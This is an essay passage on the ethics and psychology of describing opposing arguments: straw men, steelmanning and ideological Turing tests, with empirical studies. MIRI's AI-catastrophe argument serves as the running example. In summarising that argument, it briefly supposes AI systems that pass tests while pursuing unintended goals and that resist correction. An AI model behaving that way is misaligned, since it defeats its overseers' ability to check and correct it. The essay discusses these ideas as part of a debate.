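One way around the filter is to ask people who had no prior interest in the subject. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a casual poll of the American public. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. The estimate went up for 20% of them, went down for 15% and stayed the same for 65%.

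These small changes may not mean much. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round with 40 people, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. A reader of the post proposed a better explanation than public indifference to what experts think. The argument included the claim that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but the participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Many of those who trusted the experts would therefore have lowered their estimates.

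Since each person read only one short argument, the poll can't show what random people would think after hearing the whole case. Agreement among well-informed people is better evidence when they had to learn about the subject regardless of their views. Medical students, including those who arrive with doubts, have to study vaccines to qualify, so their later agreement that vaccines are safe is stronger evidence than agreement among people who sought out books on the subject. Nobody has to study the case for an AI catastrophe to become a machine-learning engineer, and most people who know the case thoroughly went looking for it.

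## What does one owe to an argument one rejects?

People blame a newspaper columnist who dismisses the case for an AI catastrophe as a fear of robots from films, but not a nurse who has never studied the case. They may have in mind any of three possible duties: to engage with an argument by hearing it out and responding to it, to understand it before judging it, or to describe it accurately if one describes it at all. Nobody can wrong an argument, so if people have these duties, they owe them to other people or to themselves.

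### Engaging with an argument

Fantl denies that people have a general duty to engage, but he sets out the reasons others have given for one. The philosopher Ralph Johnson holds that anyone who argues for a view has to answer serious objections to it. His example is John Searle's reply to L. Jonathan Cohen, who had criticised Searle's theory of speech acts. Searle wrote in a footnote that Cohen's conclusion "seems unwarranted", and gave no reasons. Johnson thinks he owed Cohen more than that, and it is hard to disagree. But Searle was defending a theory he had published, so the example gives the nurse no reason to answer MIRI.

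Mill offers a broader reason in *On Liberty*. People who silence a true opinion lose the chance to correct their mistakes, and people who silence a false one lose the clearer view of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged. As Fantl points out, nobody gets these benefits unless somebody listens. But not everyone has to listen, just as not everyone in a town has to join the fire brigade. Much the same is true if the duty rests on the rights of speakers, since a speaker whom everybody ignores may have a complaint, but not against each person who doesn't listen.

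Individuals also have little time. If an unfamiliar argument takes ten hours to learn, someone with five spare hours a week can learn 26 a year. Zack Davis, a writer on LessWrong, admits in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) that he could not state the case for Islam or for extrasensory perception as its advocates would. He considers this a gap in his knowledge but accepts it because he lacks the time to fill it.

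Answering an argument can also be much more painful for some people than for others. Fantl objects to any rule that women, black people or Jews must reason politely with people who despise them. He cites the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass. When a newspaper article denied that black people were human, Douglass responded that he could not argue and "must assert".

### Engaging with a closed mind

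Fantl thinks that engaging with an argument can even wrong the person who makes it, if the listener hides that she is unwilling to change her mind. People are less guarded with someone who seems open to persuasion. He criticises the Listening Project, a method that uses non-judgemental questions to lead people to revise their own views. He compares the false impression this gives to posing as a climate scientist in order to warn an audience about global warming.

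Hiding one's purpose is not always so bad. In an example Fantl borrows, Gabriel needs a job but is paralysed by anxiety whenever he thinks about his finances. His friend Simon invites him to an office party and introduces him to the boss without warning. Gabriel would probably be grateful, since he would like to be rid of his anxiety. But most people want to be wary of someone whose mind is closed to them, and they have good reason to be. Anyone who fakes an open mind gets past that wariness without their consent. Fantl allows exceptions, such as a member of a persecuted group who would be in danger if she showed what she thought.

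This is a good case against pretending, but people can engage without pretending, as Gregory Stoutenburg points out in a review of Fantl's book. When the Iranian president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad came to speak at Columbia University, its president, Lee Bollinger, introduced him by denouncing him for suppressing freedoms, denying the Holocaust and supporting terrorism, so nobody could have mistaken Bollinger for a sympathiser. A sceptic about AI risk can be just as honest, and far more polite, by telling a MIRI researcher that she doesn't expect to change her mind and asking him to correct her account of his view. Fantl warns that this sort of honesty often fails to persuade, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to understand.

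A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 10% chance cannot cite Fantl to excuse ignoring MIRI, because Fantl defends closed-mindedness only for people who know that the opposing argument is misleading.

### Understanding before judging

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He thought that in every subject except mathematics, part of the case for an opinion consists in showing what is wrong with the alternatives. Even a chemist has to explain why the evidence supports oxygen and not phlogiston. Someone who has never heard the alternatives may be right, but she doesn't fully know why. Mill says she must hear them "in their most plausible and persuasive form" from people who believe them, not only from her own teachers, who will attach their refutations. His model was the Roman orator Cicero, who studied his adversary's case at least as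 hard as his own.

By this standard hardly anyone is entitled to an opinion, and Mill thought that 99 in 100 educated people fell short. He considers the reply that ordinary people can leave difficult objections to experts, and answers that the experts must still know the objections in their strongest form, which requires that other people be free to state them. This answer is enough to defend free discussion, which was his main purpose, but it doesn't show that everyone must study every opposing argument.

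A more modest duty is easier to defend, and it depends on what the reader is judging. She may doubt that AI will kill everyone without reading MIRI's case, just as Davis doubts extrasensory perception, because she is judging a claim about the world and can use whatever else she knows about it. But if she says that MIRI's argument is confused, or no better than the usual predictions of doom, she is judging the argument and needs to know what it is. She also can't reasonably doubt a particular step, such as step 2, without knowing what that step is.

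### Describing an argument accurately

Someone who misdescribes an argument can harm the people who hold it, who may lose their reputation, funding or job because of something they never said. She can also harm her audience. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that a straw man works only on people who don't notice the misrepresentation, and that they can notice it only if they know the correct version. The listeners who rely on her most are therefore the least able to protect themselves. They may vote, give money or choose a career because of what she told them. If they later meet the real argument, they may have no answer to it, or may conclude that she was wrong about everything else too.

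Fantl adds that setting out the opposing case in full serves the critic's own interests, because it gives her readers the background they need to judge her argument. If they still find no flaw in it, they can't so easily dismiss it on the grounds that they lack the expertise to spot one.

A person can have a duty to describe an argument accurately even if she has no duty to engage with it or study it. She can always fulfil this duty by saying nothing, and she can also quote the argument or admit how little she knows. If the nurse tells a friend that some researchers expect AI to kill everyone and that she has never looked into why, her description is short but accurate. If she goes on to explain why they expect it, the duty to be accurate requires her to understand as much of their reasoning as she describes.

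It is harder to decide whether people owe accuracy to harmful views. Fairness may count for less when the person described has behaved badly enough. Fantl suggests that unrepentant Nazis may have lost the right not to be deceived into changing their minds. But the audience hasn't lost any rights, and a student who has heard only a caricature of a racist argument may be unable to answer a cleverer version she meets online. Her teacher can refuse to repeat the argument, or leave out parts of it and say so, without giving her a false idea of it.

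A serious enough emergency might justify lying, including about an argument. People on both sides of the AI debate may be tempted to think they are in one. Some believe that AI could kill everyone, and others believe that delaying it would lead to millions of deaths it could have prevented. If both sides lied for these reasons, the public would have no reliable account of either case and would find it harder to tell which emergency was real.

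### Three kinds of straw man

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish three kinds of straw man, developing work that Aikin began with Robert Talisse. The most familiar kind distorts something an opponent said. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Philo mentions proposals to change how the American Philosophical Association organises job interviews, because the present system is expensive and stressful. Sophia replies that it would be wrong to abandon the system completely, which nobody had proposed.

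A "weak man" is the worst argument that supporters of a view really make, which a critic picks out and refutes as if that refuted the whole view. Supporters of local food may say that it needs less transport, relies less on fertilisers made with oil and keeps local farms in business. A critic shows that the fuel savings from transport are tiny, and declares the whole movement ridiculous. Everything he says about fuel may be correct, but he misleads people by leaving out the other arguments, as a company does when it publishes only its one successful drug trial.

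A "hollow man" is a position that a critic invents and attributes to nobody in particular. Aikin and Casey's example is a 2012 newspaper column in which Peggy Noonan invented an obscene speech for "some left-wing men". Because she didn't name them, nobody could object that he had never said it.

People sometimes have good reasons to exaggerate or to pick on a bad argument. A music teacher may tell a pupil she sounds like a tortured cat. Someone discussing gay marriage may first dismiss the argument that it would allow a man to marry his box turtle, then turn to better ones. Aikin and Casey think these tactics become fallacies when people use them to end a discussion too early and to make their opponents look incompetent.

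That explains why straw men are bad for a debate, but a listener can be misinformed even if the debate continues and everyone is respectful. A better test for the duty of accuracy seems to be whether the audience will end up with a false idea of what the other side thinks. The music pupil won't, because she knows that no cat was involved.

### Dennett's rules and Caplan's test

Critics can check their descriptions before they publish them. Dennett, in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, recommends four rules, which he credits to the social psychologist Anatol Rapoport:

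1. Restate your target's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way themselves.
2. List any points on which you agree, especially if most people don't agree on them.
3. Mention anything you have learned from your target.
4. Only then say anything critical.

Accuracy depends on rule 1. Rules 2 and 3 are about goodwill, and Dennett notes that following the rules makes people more receptive to criticism. Fantl's worry applies to these two rules if the critic doesn't mean what she says. Rule 1 also makes the target the judge of the description, and some targets judge badly. They may reject any summary that shows a weakness, or accept a version that is better than anything they ever said.

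Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test uses a larger group of judges. The economist Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Writing at Econlib (2011), Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed testing this claim. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if a judge who converses with it and with a human can't tell which is which. Caplan suggested joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among five libertarians. Readers who could not tell the difference would pick out the impostor about one time in six. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

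Caplan also argued that a position is more likely to be right if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing, and less likely if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. He admitted that this works less well for very unusual views. Trammell's filter may explain why, since the people who learn to explain an unusual view are mostly those who found it convincing from the start. The test is more useful for checking descriptions than for settling who is right.

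In *Against Ideological Turing Test* (Noahpinion, 2014), Noah Smith objects that someone could pass the test without understanding anything. He quotes a passage from the Mises Institute, which promotes Austrian economics, on why nobody can consistently deny that "humans act". Smith has no idea what this means, but he thinks he could reword it and pass as an Austrian economist. He may well be right if the test is short and the questions are predictable. Judges could make it harder by asking how the view applies to a new case, or what would count against it. They could ask, for example, whether MIRI's researchers should feel safe with a system that had behaved perfectly in ten thousand tests. Someone who had only memorised the four steps might say yes, missing that a system can score well while pursuing something its makers did not intend.

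Imitation does little harm, though, if the aim is an accurate description. Readers of Smith's reworded passage would learn what Austrians say, even if Smith himself never learned it.

Smith's second complaint in Noahpinion is that people hardly ever hold such tests and mostly use the idea as a taunt. (But the blogger Leah Libresco ran one every year for atheists and Catholics, and researchers have tried similar tests in experiments.) Smith says the taunt usually amounts to demanding that a critic adopt the other side's vocabulary or premises. A critic can get around this by using her opponents' words when she reports their view and her own when she judges it. For example, she might report that MIRI's researchers talk about an AI's "goals" and then explain why she finds the word misleading.

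In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, the philosopher Michael Hannon focuses more on understanding people than on understanding their arguments. He maintains that political deliberation is valuable because it helps citizens understand one another empathetically, and that truth is not the primary goal of this kind of understanding. A voter could presumably understand a neighbour in this way even if the policies the neighbour favours would all fail.

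A critic can describe the four steps accurately without understanding MIRI's researchers in this way. But critics often go further and say why people believe in the danger, for instance that it has replaced religion in their lives. They are then describing the people themselves. That description may be correct even if those people don't recognise it, because we don't always know our own motives. But the critic needs evidence for it beyond the fact that it would explain their views.

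### When a stronger version misrepresents

Rob Bensinger argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) that steelmanning, or making an opponent's argument stronger, can misrepresent people as badly as straw-manning does. What someone believes is a question of fact, and a critic who replaces the belief with a more sensible one gets that fact wrong. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who complains that steel-man versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

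Bensinger wants to drop the word "charity" because people use it to mean both being friendly and being accurate. A critic may need to choose between the two if her opponent really does believe something foolish. He would rather people tried to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, by which he means getting the beliefs and reasoning right, not copying the jargon. He also wants them to look for cruxes, the claims that would change someone's mind.

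A steel man can even be weaker than the original argument, as a reader points out in the discussion of Davis's post. Suppose a man has five reasons for his opinion but mentions only two, because one seems too obvious to state and the others would take too long to explain. A critic who improves the two she has heard may still have a worse argument than the one he would have given if asked.

Davis defends steelmanning in a reply to Bensinger. He usually cares more about what the world is like than about what other people think of it. If someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas and he can see how to repair it, he would learn nothing by refuting the flawed version. He says programmers constantly repair colleagues' suggestions before accepting them. He would ask someone to pass a test only if he suspected them of misrepresenting him on purpose, or of making his arguments worse while believing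 they had improved them.

Bensinger and Davis disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Bensinger mainly wants to find out what somebody thinks, while Davis mainly wants to find out what is true. A steel man misrepresents an opponent only if the critic attributes it to him, which she can avoid by saying "a better argument would be". Mill recommended both practices. He wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them, but he also said that if an important truth had no opponents, we should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could invent.

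Strengthening one person's argument can also misrepresent somebody else. Aikin and Casey describe a television interview in which Leslie Stahl pointed out to the Republican politician Eric Cantor that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor wrongly denied it. A blogger then defended him by arguing that tax rates were much lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the beginning. This claim was more defensible, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made Stahl look mistaken. Aikin and Casey call this sort of unjustified improvement an "iron man".

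### Which version should a critic answer?

Critics often have to choose between an argument as published and a better one they know about. Dennett advises them to criticize the best work in a field or leave the field alone. Aikin and Casey answer that we often have to evaluate "just this argument from this arguer", even when a stronger one is possible. People have quarrelled over a choice of this kind in an essay on AI risk by the company Mechanize.

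What a critic owes an argument she rejects depends on what she wants to conclude. Suppose she is reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience. If she concludes that the book fails to establish step 3, she only has to answer the book. If she concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares have no reply to some objection, she has to check whether they replied elsewhere. If she concludes that there is no good reason to fear a catastrophe, she has to answer the strongest case she can find, whoever made it.

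In the comments on Bensinger's post, one reader applies the same reasoning to philosophy papers. When one paper criticises another, he mainly wants to know which conclusions are correct, so he thinks the critic should notice if there is a good argument close to the bad one. Bensinger agrees that anyone asking whether a claim is true should consider the strong arguments on both sides, but adds that this would be so even if nobody had published the weak argument.

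A critic can't search forever for better versions of an argument, and someone who publishes a weak one has little right to complain when she refutes it. She can be fair to him and to her readers by naming the text she is answering and claiming no more than her answer supports. Aikin and Casey suggest that she should not repair an argument if the result is unlikely to be relevant or successful, or if the repair would take time away from more important issues. They also advise against repairs that would encourage the speaker to produce more bad arguments or make earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man.

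### The four steps, described three ways

A critic could turn MIRI's argument into a straw man like this:

> Some people think that a chatbot will wake up one day, decide that it hates us and kill everyone. But computers don't have feelings, so this is science fiction.

The objection defeats the argument only because the critic has changed it. She replaces step 2, which is about training, with a machine that wakes up. Step 3 is about what would be useful to a system with almost any goal, and she replaces it with hatred. Because she attributes the argument only to "some people", nobody can complain that she has misquoted them.

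A more sympathetic critic might offer a steel man:

> The serious worry about AI is that companies will hand important decisions to systems nobody fully understands. Some of these systems will fail, and criminals will misuse others. Governments should therefore make companies test them.

Many people would find this version more convincing than the original, and the critic may believe every word of it. But it leaves out steps 3 and 4 and the conclusion that disaster is likely. MIRI's researchers would probably not be satisfied with tests that a system could pass while pursuing its own goals. The new version is also unfair to Thorstad, because anyone who took it for MIRI's real view would think his paper on step 3 addressed a claim nobody believed. The critic could fix both problems by presenting the new version as her own reason for concern.

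A sceptic who wants to reject the argument without misrepresenting it could write:

> MIRI's researchers expect companies to build AI that is more capable than people at nearly all tasks, because the leading companies are trying to and progress need not stop at the human level. They say that training adjusts a system until it scores well, but that a good score doesn't show what the system will pursue afterwards, so its goals will probably conflict with ours. They think it would then have reason to gain resources and resist correction, and would be capable enough to succeed. They conclude that AI will very probably kill everyone unless governments act soon. Evidence that training reliably produces the goals its designers intended, even in situations very different from training, would count against their argument. I don't trust the step from how systems are trained to the conclusion that their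 goals will probably conflict with ours, though I can't show that it is false. I have never trained a neural network, and I can't tell whether MIRI's comparison between training and evolution is a good one. Most of what I know about the subject comes from people who were already worried. I would trust the step more if researchers who disagree with MIRI kept finding unintended goals in the systems they tested. I am not saying that MIRI has made a mistake, or that AI is safe.

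The sceptic's first paragraph contains only what MIRI's researchers think, and her second contains only what she thinks. She gives their conclusion at full strength, although a milder one would be easier to live with, and she gives step 2 in the form they need. The short version of that step is only that present training methods do not reliably determine a system's goals, and many people who expect no catastrophe would agree. To reach a 90% chance of extinction, MIRI's researchers also have to hold that those goals will almost certainly conflict with ours, and she doesn't trust this part.

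If she distrusts step 2 enough to give it a probability of 0.3 and leaves the other three steps at 0.8, the probability that all four are true falls from 41% to about 15%. A MIRI researcher can ask her why she chose 0.3 and look for the kind of evidence she says would change her mind.

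## Do people who reject a view describe it accurately?

Most people who describe an opposing view spend far less time on it than a sceptic who takes an afternoon to make her account of MIRI's argument fair. Psychologists have tested how accurately people describe opposing views, usually on well-known political questions. In some experiments, participants imitated their opponents so well that readers couldn't tell the imitations from the real thing. In others, they got the opposing case noticeably wrong.

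### Hawks and doves

In an early version of the test, in 1972, Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported the Vietnam War (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves) to write statements that a typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that a typical dove would endorse. New groups of hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements written for their own side. According to a summary by Clark McCauley that Econlib (2013) quotes, hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves, but also 11 of the 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by other doves.

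The doves did exaggerate, but anyone who judged them only by the 16 rejected statements would have blamed them for disagreements among hawks. A reader of Econlib's post suggested that the doves may have accurately described a slightly different group, since the people a dove calls hawks may be more extreme than the people who call themselves hawks.

### Brexit, vaccines and veganism

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a much larger test on British disputes over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each dispute. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might offer, which made 1,200 reasons on each topic. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, each rated 60 reasons from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") without knowing who had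 written them.

The researchers chose two standards for passing before collecting the data. Under the absolute standard, an imitation passed if a person who held the view rated it 6 or 7. Under the relative standard, it passed if that rating was at least as high as the average rating, rounded to the nearest whole number, that people who held the view gave to genuine reasons from their own side.

| Writers | Posing as | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of genuine reasons | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
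|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| For vaccines | Against vaccines | 5.00 | 5.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | For vaccines | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 44% | 66% |

Brand and colleagues conclude that the two sides understand each other well, although they admit one could see the pass rates as either a surprising success or a surprising failure. The averages are easier to interpret, because many genuine reasons must also have fallen short of the standard. On average, imitations did slightly worse than genuine reasons in all six rows. The gap was tiny when vegans posed as non-vegans and largest, at three quarters of a point, when opponents of vaccination posed as supporters.

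The relative standard was very lenient for vegans. Non-vegans' agreement with the reasons against being vegan averaged 4.49, which rounds down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass with a reason that left non-vegans indifferent. Non-vegans agreed slightly more with the reasons for being vegan (4.55 on average), so a vegan who misread the instructions and defended veganism twice would have done about as well as one who followed them. People can agree with a statement that has nothing to do with why they hold their view, so their agreement is weak evidence that someone has described the view correctly.

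Before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers also put them into the first person and removed sarcasm and insults, which many writers had included. One writer had called vaccine refusers idiots for thinking they would become magnetic or have trackers in them. The raters saw only a plain first-person statement of those fears. The test needed this editing because the insults would have revealed the writers' own views, but it made the descriptions fairer than the originals.

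### Democrats and Republicans in disguise

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, reports a study by Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols. In 2019 they recruited 902 American Democrats and Republicans online and asked each to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the prompts at random, so about half of the writers had to lie about their party. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them.

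A second group of 746 partisans each read 16 statements, guessed which were real, and could earn up to $4 for correct guesses. The researchers scored them with a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A reader's score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of real statements she calls real, F is the proportion of fakes she calls real, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reader who calls 60% of both kinds real scores zero, however much she trusts people in general. One who calls 70% of real statements and 60% of fakes real scores about 0.27. Readers from both parties scored close to zero. They did no better with statements from their own side than with those from the other, and their confidence in a guess was unrelated to whether it was right.

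The fake statements also sounded just as partisan as the real ones, so the writers had not made their opponents seem milder or more extreme than they were. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

Readers can score at chance on a test like this because the fakes are convincing or because the readers are poor judges. To check whether the fakes differed detectably from the real statements, the researchers ran both through software. One statistical model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, and a later one did better, so there was a difference that the readers missed. It may have had little to do with politics. A commenter who tried the test recognised a real statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. A Democrat may know exactly why people vote Republican and still have no personal story about deciding to do so.

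### Straw men about health care

Mike Yeomans reached a gloomier conclusion in *The straw man effect* (2022), finding that partisans had only a limited ability to reproduce the other side's case. He asked Americans who supported or opposed ObamaCare, President Obama's health insurance law, to describe the most common arguments for and against it, and he rewarded them for accuracy. He then used software to compare their imitations of the other side with genuine arguments. The imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, whereas the doves of 1972 had made hawks sound too extreme. Politically sophisticated people described their own side's arguments better than other people did, but they were no better at describing their opponents' arguments.

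The two American studies, by Yeomans and by Mastroianni and colleagues, conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that people were poor at telling genuine arguments from imitations and that software could do it. They differ mainly in what they counted as success. Many writers will pass a test that only requires fooling readers, because readers are poor at spotting imitations, but a writer who has to match what her opponents really say can fail even if no reader notices.

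The studies may disagree partly because of their topics. Someone pretending to be a Republican can write about abortion, taxes or guns and avoid whatever she doesn't understand, but someone imitating an opponent of ObamaCare has to write about one complicated law. Yeomans also asked for the most common arguments, so a writer could lose marks for an argument that opponents make only rarely, whereas Brand and colleagues asked only for reasons that somebody might give. Payment doesn't explain the disagreement, since both American studies rewarded good imitations, while Brand and colleagues paid a flat £1.75 and still got fairly good ones.

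Listing a reason is also easier than reconstructing an argument. "Premiums will go up" is a familiar reason to oppose a health insurance law. The argument behind it might be that if insurers must accept sick people at the same price as everyone else, healthy people will wait until they are ill to buy insurance, leaving insurers with only the most expensive customers. A supporter of the law could list the reason without knowing the argument. This may be part of why people did worse on health care than on veganism, but none of the three studies compared the two tasks, and someone could write 100 words on why they are a Democrat without giving an argument.

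People usually seem to understand their opponents less well in surveys than in imitation tests. For example, Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think that sexism exists, and Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders. Mastroianni and colleagues suspect that some people give such answers to express dislike, and that researchers tend to pick questions on which they expect large errors. The surveys also test a different kind of knowledge, since a person can know the usual case for open borders without knowing how many Democrats accept it. She may be even worse at guessing what a particular opponent thinks. According to Nautilus' *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (2024), researchers in Oxford and London found that 256 Americans were poor at such guesses. Even a sceptic who can state the four steps perfectly should therefore ask a particular MIRI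 researcher what he or she believes before describing it to others.

### Does contempt make people less accurate?

Before they wrote their reasons, participants in the Brexit and veganism parts of Brand and colleagues' study said whether they thought their opponents were ignorant, irrational or immoral. Those who passed the test thought better of their opponents. The difference was small on Brexit, where 41% of those who passed denied that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed.

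The second result depends on the absolute standard, which 71% of non-vegans' imitations met but only 32% of vegans'. Under the relative standard, the figures were 56% and 58%. The difference between the groups under the absolute standard could produce such a result even if contempt made nobody less accurate. Suppose that 30% of vegans and 80% of non-vegans deny that their opponents are immoral, which is plausible because many vegans think that eating meat is wrong. Suppose also that, within each group, this opinion is unrelated to how well people imitate the other side. Vegans would account for about 70% of the failures but only about 31% of the passes, so the proportion who deny that their opponents are immoral would be 45% among the failures and 64% among the passes.

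Even a firm correlation would not show which came first. Contempt might make people careless about what their opponents think. Ignorance of the other side's reasons might instead produce contempt, because people whose reasons we don't know can seem to have none. A 2020 study by Stanley and others, cited by Brand and colleagues, gives some support to this second explanation. It found that people thought better of their opponents after seeing the reasons for the opposing view. A third possibility is that people who spend time with their opponents come to both know and like them. But people who said they often read about a topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass. On vaccination, those who often had such discussions did slightly worse.

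People can also imitate a view convincingly while despising it. In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a black police officer in Colorado Springs, posed on the telephone as a white supremacist who wanted to join the Ku Klux Klan, while a white colleague attended meetings in person. Stallworth's imitation held up through many conversations with people who had good reason to look for an impostor. David Duke, the Klan's leader, helped speed up his application, and the local chapter eventually wanted to put him in charge.

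None of these studies measured distrust of an argument. A vegan can think meat-eaters are decent people with bad arguments, or selfish people whose reasoning is clear. To find out whether distrust causes misdescription, researchers would have to create the distrust themselves. They could give participants the same unfamiliar argument, tell a random half that its author had a record of misleading people, and ask everyone to explain it a day later. If the warned group made more mistakes, distrust would be the cause. The researchers would also have to record reading time, since the warned group might understand the argument less well only because they stopped reading halfway through.

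### What arguing for the other side does to people

If stating an opposing argument well makes people believe it, a sceptic can't practise describing MIRI's case without becoming less sceptical. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, looked for such changes in 203 students at an American university, all of whom had definite opinions on contentious topics such as abortion. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to argue against their own opinion. In the first two terms, 153 students prepared for 25 minutes and then debated in pairs by text message for another 25. In a later term, 50 students wrote essays instead. Other participants judged how persuasive each student was and who was pretending, and students who seemed both persuasive and genuine could earn a $24 bonus.

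The students used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with a statement on the topic. Those who wrote an essay for the other side moved 0.91 of a point towards it on average (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.21), and those who debated for it moved 0.61 of a point (0.43 to 0.78). Students who debated for their own side moved only 0.18 of a point. About two weeks later, the essay writers were still 0.73 of a point from where they had started, and those who had debated for the other side were 0.50 of a point away.

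The students' feelings about people who disagreed with them changed less reliably. Right after the exercise, about 60% of those who had written for the other side felt less animosity, but this fell to 38% at the follow-up. Among those who had debated for the other side, the share was a little under half at first and about half later. Gamba and colleagues suggest that live debate makes the improvement last. That is possible, but only 13 of the students who had written for the other side answered the follow-up survey, and the essay sessions took place shortly after the 2024 presidential election. The researchers also detected no difference in animosity between students who debated for the other side and those who debated for their own, so debating either side may have caused some of the improvement.

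The change in opinion suggests that describing an argument can affect one's own view, but it doesn't show that understanding an argument requires accepting it. A student who moves one point from "strongly disagree" still disagrees, and more than half of those who had argued for the other side were no closer to it at the follow-up than at the start. The students whom judges picked as authentic also did not reliably move further than the rest, as they might have if understanding a case produced acceptance.

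The students also had to find the best case for the other side and leave out whatever might weaken it, which an accurate description would include. Some probably learned something while preparing and changed their minds for good reasons. Others may have changed their minds because they had just spent an hour thinking about one side.

If a sceptic thought a catastrophe 10% likely before she wrote out MIRI's case and 15% likely afterwards, she can ask which premise she now finds more plausible and what she learned about it. If she can't name anything, writing out the case may itself have raised her estimate.

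### What the tests leave out

Caplan's original proposal included an hour of questioning. The written tests have none, and a commenter on Mastroianni and colleagues' study objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican". Mastroianni and colleagues agree that questioning might expose more pretenders, but add that readers may not know what to ask and that sincere people might also look suspicious. Gamba and colleagues' debaters did have to respond to someone, but each debated a student who shared their real opinion. A student pretending to support abortion rights therefore faced an opponent of abortion, who was poorly placed to notice mistakes in the case for abortion rights.

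People can also pass without understanding how an opponent's reasons fit together. Suppose a critic of MIRI, asked for three reasons to fear advanced AI, writes that machines may become more capable than people, that nobody knows how to control such machines, and that many experts are worried. MIRI's researchers would probably agree with all three. But she may think that, in their view, the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious and resents us. Her list doesn't reveal this misunderstanding because it leaves out how the reasons are supposed to lead to the conclusion. Brand and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call accurate imitation "necessary if not sufficient" for productive disagreement, and they deliberately did not ask for good or coherent reasons.

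They wanted reasons that a random member of the other side would agree with. That makes sense for Brexit, where every voter's reasons count equally, but for a technical argument that test could favor a straw man. If the judges were people who fear AI because of films, they might prefer the story about the resentful machine to an accurate summary of step 2. The critic should choose judges who accept the particular argument she claims to describe.

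She also has more chances to go wrong when an argument has several steps. The best pass rate for single reasons in the British study was 71%. If she has that chance of getting each of four steps right, and her mistakes are independent, her chance of getting all four right is about 25%. She may also know the topic less well than Americans know Democrats and Republicans, whom they hear about every day. Most people have never heard anyone explain how training could give an AI system a goal its makers did not intend.

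Judges who know that a critic disagrees with them may also mark her down just for disagreeing. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* describes 11 experiments with 3,396 adults, in which people talked to a listener and found out only afterward whether the listener agreed with them. They thought listeners who disagreed had listened less well, even when the listeners had behaved the same way. So when a MIRI researcher or a sceptic says the other hasn't understood him, the complaint is weak evidence until somebody points to the sentence that misstates his view. The British and American tests avoided this bias by hiding who had written what.

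Outside the laboratory, nobody pays critics to be accurate, but *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) gives some reason to hope that they benefit from accuracy anyway. Participants read exchanges in which one speaker argued for a charity and a second argued for a different one. The second speaker restated the first one's case accurately, distorted it, or did not mention it. Participants found speakers who distorted it less trustworthy and less reasonable. But they had just read the original case. Readers of a column about MIRI have usually not read MIRI's own arguments, so a columnist who distorts them may not seem any less trustworthy or reasonable.

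A better test would also ask the critic about new cases and contrary evidence. The questioners would be people who accept the argument and don't know whether the critic does. They could then compare the critic's answers with other believers' answers to the same questions. Forecasters who disagree about AI risk have at least tried to summarise each other's arguments, which is closer to this test than listing three reasons for eating meat.

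## What happened when forecasters who disagree about AI risk studied each other's arguments?

Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing it and summarising each other's views. At the end, every sceptic still gave a lower chance of catastrophe than anyone on the other side did. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute.

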